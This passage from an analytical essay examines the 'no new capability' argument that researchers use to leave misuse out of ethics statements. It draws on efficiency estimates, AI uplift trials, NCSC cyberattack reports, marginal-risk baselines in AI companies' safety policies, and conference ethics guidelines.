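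In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since given a best guess of a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Such figures are uncertain partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and because tests of ability become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could seriously bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

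A simpler method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 60-fold a year. The estimate depends on the author's judgment about how to weight the different performance levels.

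Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them, usually per token (a word or part of a word). According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could beat it on a set of PhD-level science questions for 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the price of that level of performance falling 40-fold each year. For other tests and performance levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold in total between 2020 and 2026.

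The price of a token can be misleading, however, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole test. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, then estimated that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

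Gundlach's team looked separately at open-weight models to find out how much of the fall in prices came from better methods. Any company can offer these models to customers, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the team attributed a threefold fall each year to better methods.

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Fall per year |
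|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | training to a fixed level of performance | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI | training, including later refinement of the model | best guess in early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | training to a fixed level of performance | 2023–2025 | about 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 at science | 2023–early 2025 | 40-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a whole test at a fixed score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |

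The threefold fall that Gundlach's team attributed to better methods is in the cost of running models, whereas Ho's 2.8-fold fall is in the cost of training them, so the similar figures do not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that several such estimates measure different things.

These estimates disagree about the rate, but all of them show rapid change. At 2.8-fold a year, a cost falls by about 96% in three years. The price study also found that running the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. It is existing capabilities that get cheaper, and the "no new capability" argument is about those.

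### A few large innovations or many small ones?

These totals don't show what a typical paper contributed. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient in a year. If 100 techniques contributed equally, each cut the cost by about 1%. If two techniques produced the whole gain equally, each cut the cost by about 42%, and a statement in any of the other 98 papers that its technique made no difference to cost would be correct.

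Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this split by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with the LSTM, a design that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

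Gundlach and Fogelson's team attribute most of the gap between the factors of 7.9 and 22,000 to two innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. One is the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the experiments show it is about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The other is Chinchilla scaling, which comes from a 2022 finding that developers should spend more of their compute on extra training text and less on making the model bigger.

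The researchers then extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their own total is 3,360 before rounding. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally.

This is good evidence for authors who say that their improvement hardly matters. If two innovations produced most of the savings, the typical paper on training methods probably saved very little. But an author would need more than this to justify leaving out misuse.

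A saving that is small compared with the transformer's can still matter to a misuser. Most of the ordinary improvements gave savings of less than 1.5-fold. Under the invented cost formula used earlier, a full 1.5-fold saving would increase the number of potential misusers by 84%.

Incremental work can also produce large savings. Developers were already spending their training compute on larger models and more data, and Chinchilla scaling was a better way to divide it between the two. It required no new kind of model, and the researchers who discovered it could correctly have said that they were only improving on existing practice.

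Authors also cannot always tell which kind of improvement they have made. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small experiment, and most academic authors can afford only small experiments.

The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. The researchers say the difference could come from better training data or from a long tail of innovations they did not examine, which would mean that ordinary papers deserve some of the credit after all.

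Data may be the larger omission. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared successive model designs and successive public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Most of the gains in this small-scale test came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* likewise estimates that, with data and model size held fixed, better algorithms improved efficiency by only about 1.6-fold a year. A paper on filtering web pages might therefore matter more than one on network design, though its authors would probably find misuse harder to imagine.

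The experiments also cover only the initial training of a model. They would not measure the effect of LoRA, which greatly helped people make deepfakes by making it cheaper to adapt a trained model. They would also not measure the effect of the training methods that taught language models to follow instructions, which made the models far more useful to people without technical skills.

People with small budgets gained less from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have saved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they would expect from better hardware. But small developers can also use *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. Misusers can also download models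 that large developers have trained. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in October 2026 only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Trials with and without a model

A fall in cost doesn't show that anyone can do more harm. Trials address this more directly by measuring *uplift*, the gain in what people can do with a tool compared with people who lack it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

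uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If 10% of people complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model, the uplift is 2. If nobody completes it without the model and some people complete it with the model, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro's team treat as a sign of a new capability. The "no new capability" argument rules out only this infinite case. An uplift of 5 would be compatible with everything Biggs and colleagues wrote about building on existing methods.

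Two early studies, published in 2024 by the research institute RAND and the AI developer OpenAI, tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit. The studies covered planning and finding information, and people who can write a plan may still fail in the laboratory. The lack of statistical significance means that chance could easily have produced differences of the size they found, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

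Developers have since tested their own models, and Anthropic has reported its results as uplift ratios. Vaccaro's team reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised them for small samples, missing control groups and methods too inconsistent to compare. The few hands-on laboratory studies before 2026 were either brief or had ten participants or fewer. If ten people are split into two groups of five, one more success raises a group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so a trial of that size can't establish much, whether its result is alarming or reassuring.

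Vaccaro and colleagues think safety trials should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying, for which they suggest a ratio of 5 as an example. They also say that researchers who find no significant difference should then run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Authors who say their work adds no misuse risk are claiming that such an effect can be ruled out, almost always without a test.

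### The 2026 laboratory trial

The largest public trial of laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

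The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with the models having had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

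The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than one that includes everyone, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups. Participants with models also completed this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

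Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that using a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A fivefold average increase is therefore very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a doubling is still possible.

The participants' experience helps explain why models with high scores on biology tests did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But they often made mistakes when a task called for specific genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Another barrier was holding people back, and written advice did little to remove it.

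The trial left out some difficulties a real misuser would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It may also have underestimated what people could do with more practice using the models, and today's models are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst case.

For incremental papers, the choice of comparison is a more basic limitation. The trial compared access to several models with access to none, so its estimate reflects everything that went into those models. GPT-5 came out in the sixth week of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last, and the researchers added both to the choices. That made sense for measuring what people can do with current tools, but the main result doesn't show whether the newer models helped more than the older ones. A "no new capability" argument is about that kind of difference. Most other uplift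 trials also compare access to models with no access.

### Familiar cyberattacks, more often

Trials measure what people can do when researchers ask them to. Some of the most relevant evidence on what attackers actually do comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), by three NCSC staff members, discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", which are AI attack programs much like those in the papers that Happe and Cito audited. The frameworks' developers originally intended them for testing an organisation's defences.

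*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that the tools the AI agents used gave them no new capability. Yet it credited the agent frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The frameworks worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and were cheap to run at scale. Attackers combined them with inexpensive open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

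A paper on such a framework could quote the NCSC to support its claim that the framework adds no new capability. That claim would be right, but the quotation would not support leaving out misuse. The NCSC agreed with something very close to the first two of the argument's five steps and still reported more attacks, so the third step, that the work adds no real misuse risk, does not follow.

Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had given the same explanation three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports him as saying that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. If a weakness has been safe only because nobody had time to look for it, making the search easier puts it at risk.

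This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial. Martin's report doesn't give the number of attacks before and after September, and an agency watching for AI-assisted attacks may notice more of them. As recently as November 3, officials said experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attackers might also have been more active that autumn for unrelated reasons.

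Polls of American adults found no detectable increase in cyber incidents between June and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. The polls don't contradict the NCSC, which described attacks on organisations, because they covered individuals in another country and ended around the time the rise began. But they are a reason not to assume that cheaper attacks had already harmed the general public by then.

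The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks make so much noise that they are easy to detect. Defenders use AI too, and software companies have been fixing flaws at record rates. However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expects attackers to gain more for now, because organisations cannot yet use AI as freely in defence. All this affects how much harm a better framework causes. It would also be useful for an ethics statement to say that basic precautions stop these attacks, so that readers can take them.

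A framework that adds no new capability when it runs on one model may add one when somebody connects it to a stronger model. On December 1, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network that the government's AI Security Institute had built for testing attacks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

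### What can anyone measure about a single paper?

Efficiency experiments are the easiest of these methods to apply to a single paper. Authors who improve a method can measure how much less compute, data or money it takes to reach the same result, and many already do so to show that the method works. These measurements show how far the need for one resource has fallen at the scale the authors tested, but not whether a lack of that resource had been stopping misusers.

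A user trial could answer more of the question, but it would need a very large number of participants to detect a small improvement. If 10% of people completed a harmful task without a model, 20% with an existing model and 22% with an improved one, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the existing model's benefit. To detect the improved model's additional benefit, they would need about 6,500 in each group. That total of 13,000 is about 85 times as many people as Active Site recruited. So the lack of a trial showing that a particular paper helps misusers is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

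Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by recording how far people progress and not just whether they finish, as Hong and colleagues did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift varies with scores on standard tests, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. In principle, authors could use this method to predict the uplift from their own improvement. For now the prediction would be poor, because there are few good trials to learn from and the 2026 trial found that models with high test scores did not help much in the laboratory.

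Field reports can sometimes identify the tool used in an attack. The NCSC named six attack frameworks, including Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. Developers who release a program under its own name can therefore find out later whether criminals are using it, and then update its documentation or restrict access to new versions. But when a technique is one of hundreds used in other people's models, investigators are unlikely to trace an attack back to the paper that introduced the technique.

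## "Already available" compared with what?

The 2026 laboratory trial compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. Authors who make the "no new capability" argument compare their method with the one published before it. Both comparisons measure marginal risk, but the choice of baseline can determine the result. The ten-second voice copier adds risk only for people with very little recorded speech online if the baseline is the five-minute program. If the baseline is a world without voice-cloning software, it endangers almost everyone who has posted a video of themselves talking.

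### Six steps for assessing added risk

In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether open-weight models made misuse much easier or mostly repeated what people could already find online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought the dispute arose partly because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem. They proposed six steps for assessing how much misuse risk an open-weight model adds:

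1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison with existing tools matters because a model can look dangerous and still add very little risk. An open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues warn that researchers who don't spell out the comparison may reach completely different conclusions about the same model. Existing defences matter too, because an email filter, for example, may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a program wrote it.

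Kapoor's team checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but can't by itself show that open-weight models have increased the risk to society. By the same logic, it can't show that the risk hasn't increased. The team concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the added risk, which is different from concluding that the risk was low.

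The "no new capability" argument stops at the second step. Biggs and colleagues, for instance, didn't discuss who might misuse the technology, what defences existed or what their improvement would change for a misuser.

Kapoor's team examined two kinds of misuse. One was using software to find security flaws automatically, where they judged the added risk from open-weight models to be low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and the team knew of no evidence that any had successfully automated this search with an open-weight model. Defenders could also use the models to find and fix flaws.

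For sexual deepfakes, they judged the added risk considerable. A single Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older tools, but fine-tuned open-weight models could depict a particular person and were easy for non-experts to use. A careful comparison with existing tools can therefore show a large added risk even when the misuse is old.

Such assessments also go out of date. The low rating for flaw-finding software rested partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Some of the attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 used open-weight models, so applying the same six steps now might produce a different rating.

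### No AI, old AI or the latest AI?

Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including older technology and closed models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but finds the right baseline unclear. It could be the world with or without current AI systems, and with or without the company's own. If a company also counted the systems it expects its rivals to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

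Some researchers compare the risk with AI to the risk without it. To estimate how much language models add to the risk of an attack, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without them, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. This baseline becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads, because nobody can observe, for example, how much fraud there would be today without AI.

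Another option is to compare a new model with the AI available at a fixed date, such as 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline because it leaves out most modern systems. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. The paper reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

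Suppose criminals commit 1,000 successful voice frauds a year with existing software. Ten new programs then come out, one after another, and each raises the previous yearly number by 5%.

| Program | Frauds per year | Increase over the previous program | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 1,000 | | |
| 1st | 1,050 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 1,103 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 1,276 | 5% | 28% |
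| 9th | 1,551 | 5% | 55% |
| 10th | 1,629 | 5% | 63% |

Each developer can truthfully say that the new program adds only 5% to what was already available. But ten such programs together add 63%, because the increases compound (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any program that raised fraud by more than 50%. The ninth program would trigger the rule if the baseline were fixed at the start, but no program would if the baseline moved after every release. Developers could then stay under even a much stricter limit by taking smaller steps, since 49 programs that each add 1% produce about the same total.

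*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models could be valuable, but says that basing open-weight release decisions on comparisons with a developer's own previous release is "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

The percentages also don't show that each program adds more frauds than the last. The first adds 50 a year and the tenth adds 78, though both are increases of 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for the related reason that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

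A fixed baseline can mislead in the other direction. Once the tenth program is out, there are 629 more frauds a year than at the start, but withdrawing that program alone would prevent only 78 of them. The 78 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the tenth program, and the 629 for deciding whether voice fraud has become intolerable.

Some developers who favour comparison with existing models recognise that small increases add up. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider the added risk minimal if a model offers only what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light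 measures for those well below them.

Under that rule, the same model could need standard checks this year and only light ones next year, although it would be no less useful to a criminal. Closed models are also a questionable baseline for misuse, because the companies that run them can block users and filter requests. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across releases, and they want developers to periodically review whether the release threshold should change. They also describe research in which people adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then compared them with both open and closed models. Using both helps show how much the result depends on the baseline.

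### When a rival has already released something similar

AI companies' safety policies are the best-documented case of the "already available" argument. These policies describe which dangerous capabilities call for extra safeguards and what the safeguards will be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examines them. Thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

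OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day.

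Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

Meta's version was even closer to the "no new capability" argument. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the other could still enable the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

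For some threats, more recent policies compare models with a baseline from a fixed date. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use a model to develop new biological or chemical weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Its example of the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

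| Policy | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft, 2025 | available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Meta, 2025 | a world without that particular model |
| OpenAI, 2026, known biological and chemical threats | tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2026, lowest tier for cyberattacks | publicly available resources |
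| Anthropic, 2026, new biological and chemical weapons | for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline for one danger and a moving one for another in the same document. Its middle tier for cyberattacks includes models that substantially help small organisations "by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could fit that description by automating familiar attacks, so a developer could not show that a model falls outside it just by pointing out that the attacks are old. However, OpenAI's examples for the tier also mention technical novelty.

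According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when they decide on security measures, which protect a model from threats such as theft. This makes some sense, since guarding a model closely achieves less if anyone can download an equally capable one. The researchers found it less clear whether companies could use the same reasoning to relax safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping criminals.

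### Should standards depend on what rivals do?

Williams and colleagues say a company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival must establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough to pass the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still determining whether the model required them.

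Even with good information about the rival, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose a careful company's model refuses to help 1,000 would-be fraudsters. If 300 of them have never heard of the rival's unguarded model or can't get it to run, the refusals stop those 300, even if the other 700 switch.

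Comparison with rivals can also weaken standards across a whole industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against it. Williams and colleagues describe both a sudden race to the bottom and a slow "boiling frog" process, in which many small increases in risk go unnoticed.

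A gradual increase would be easier to notice if companies stated how much total risk they would accept. Stelling's team from SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' policies. Every company scored below 25% on defining its limits in terms that outsiders could check.

Older industries often use absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

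European transport regulators do use a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. None of the ten voice programs would meet this standard, because each is 5% worse than the last. Also, a new railway system may replace an old one, whereas a new AI model is usually added to those already in use.

Pointing to others may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

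The companies reply that absolute standards can hurt careful developers without reducing risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 policy that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

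Anthropic gives the fullest version of this reply. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the more careful ones would be less able to study safety. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures.

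This is a serious argument about safeguards that are burdensome and work only if rivals adopt them too. It is less persuasive for safeguards that stop some misusers whatever rivals do. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Even if the argument justifies relaxing a safeguard, it doesn't justify leaving the overall risk unreported. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still assesses both overall and marginal risk in its regular risk reports.

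### From company policies to single papers

Authors are often better placed than companies to compare their work with what came before. A company usually can't inspect a rival's model closely, but authors can often run the earlier method next to their own, and reviewers expect them to.

Such tests don't show whether the earlier method was available to a misuser in practice, though. A scammer may never have heard of the five-minute voice copier, or may have failed to install it. He might also get more from both programs than from either one alone, using the newer one for people with little recorded speech online and the older one for everyone else. Biggs and colleagues' phrase "already available to anyone" doesn't account for these possibilities.

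The companies' best reply is much weaker when authors use it to justify not mentioning misuse. A company with strict safeguards may lose customers to a careless rival, but authors who mention misuse lose a little space at most, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward openness about negative impacts. The reply is stronger when authors have more to lose, such as when they are deciding whether to withhold code or delay publication, since a competing group might get the credit if they do.

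Companies' danger thresholds are also a poor guide for most papers. OpenAI's 2026 framework covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. An author who adopted that threshold would hardly ever have to mention fraud, harassment or surveillance, the kinds of misuse conferences ask about.

Researchers writing a single paper can't keep track of the total risk from a whole field either. A regulator could plausibly follow the thirteen organisations that GovAI counted, but a single large conference receives thousands of papers a year. Authors can still name the baseline they are using and say how old it is, so that readers can at least ask what has changed since.

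Mistakes about the baseline are harder to correct for published research than for a closed model. If a company relaxes a closed model's safeguards and then finds that a rival's model was less capable than it thought, it can restore the safeguards. Authors can't recall a published method, just as developers can't recall an open-weight model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised in their 2025 clauses to tell the public if they relaxed their safeguards because of a rival. Under those clauses, the availability of something similar could justify doing less about a risk, but the companies would have to disclose the change. The "no new capability" argument has no such requirement, and authors use it to justify leaving misuse out of an ethics statement.

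Leaving out misuse also makes the next paper's comparison harder. Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again after any material change to its data, training or design, instead of relying on earlier safety assessments. In a series of incremental papers, there may be no earlier assessment to rely on. If the tenth paper says it adds little to the ninth, and the ninth said the same about the eighth, a reader could go back to the first paper without finding a description of the misuse. The first paper might not contain one if, as with LoRA, there was little reason to foresee the misuse when it was written.

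## What are the best reasons for leaving misuse out?

Authors can defend leaving misuse out without claiming that their method adds no new capability. The conference may not require a discussion of misuse, and a warning might give misusers useful information. Authors may also be unable to predict misuse, or may doubt that anything they write will make a difference. Each of these reasons is sound for some papers.

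### The exemption for generic algorithms

NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to a particular application. It asks authors to point out a harmful use when there is a "direct path" to it, such as from a better generative model to deepfakes. A paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that the algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster.

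A better face generator and a faster training algorithm could both lead to more deepfakes, but the algorithm leaves a misuser with more work. A misuser only has to run the face generator, but to use the algorithm they have to collect pictures, design a generator of their own and train it. The algorithm also speeds up the training of models that find tumours or forecast rain.

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) explains that the effects of general methods are hard to assess. Ethical concerns are easier to see in deployed applications, such as surveillance systems, than in the methods behind them. Like TMLR, the guidelines also note that effects often come from the combined progress of many papers. Another reason to leave misuse out is that a warning about a generic algorithm would tell readers almost nothing. Every paper on training algorithms could carry the same warning,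 and the authors probably know no more about deepfakes than their readers do.

These reasons excuse a great deal of incremental work, but none of them depends on the work being incremental. They exempt even a completely new training algorithm, but not a slight improvement to a face generator. Yet the algorithm could lead to more deepfakes than the improved generator if it halved the cost of training every image model. The exemption still makes sense because researchers have little specific to say about how such an algorithm may be misused, even if its effects are large.

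The NeurIPS rule used to make it harder to leave misuse out. NeurIPS (2022) told authors that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". It also told them to point out a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work". Neither clause appears in the 2026 wording. Authors can now more easily reply that a risk belongs to the whole field, which the second clause would have ruled out.

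The 2026 wording also varies slightly between documents. In the checklist that Gema and colleagues completed, authors should point out a direct path "if there is" one, but in its separate guide to the checklist, NeurIPS writes "if you see" one. On a literal reading of the guide, authors who never looked for a direct path don't have to point one out.

### Fine-tuning and other hard cases

NeurIPS doesn't say whether papers on fine-tuning methods need to discuss misuse. The table compares what a deepfake maker would still have to do with each of four improvements.

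| Improvement | What the misuser still has to do | Is the path direct? |
|---|---|---|
| A better face generator | run it | yes, as in NeurIPS's example |
| A method for teaching an image generator one particular subject | collect a few photographs and run the method | almost certainly |
| A general fine-tuning method | choose an image generator, collect photographs and adapt the generator | unclear |
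| A generic training algorithm | collect many pictures, then design and train a generator | no, as in NeurIPS's example |

Someone who wants to misuse a general fine-tuning method can download a finished image generator and apply the method to it, which removes most of the work. The method is therefore less generic than it looks, even though people can also use it on language models and medical models.

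The answer can also change over time. LoRA's developers could hardly have foreseen deepfakes, but someone who publishes a slightly better version today can look up what people did with the original. The new paper has a more direct path to misuse even though it is less original, so in this case the existence of an earlier method is a reason to discuss misuse.

One possible test is whether people could add the improvement to an existing harmful tool without doing further research. A better version of LoRA would meet this test, but so might a generic training algorithm, since people also use those to fine-tune image generators. If the new algorithm cut the time needed for a deepfake model from 15 minutes to 12, few readers would want a warning about it. Authors must therefore also judge whether the change would matter to a misuser, and they could reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

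### Could a warning help misusers?

Authors who describe a possible misuse may give somebody the idea. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes several ways in which true information can create risk:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable person needs.
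- An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a particularly powerful idea, even one that is already public.

Attention matters because there are countless ways to do harm, and someone who wants to do it has to search for an effective one. Experts shorten that search when they publicly discuss the greatest vulnerabilities. Bostrom therefore thinks, as Esvelt does, that discussing information that is already public can do further harm.

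Suppose the ten-second voice copier defeats the voice checks at one bank. If the paper's ethics statement names the bank, criminals will know where to start. Saying only that voice copiers can help scammers would do much less harm, because scammers already know this.

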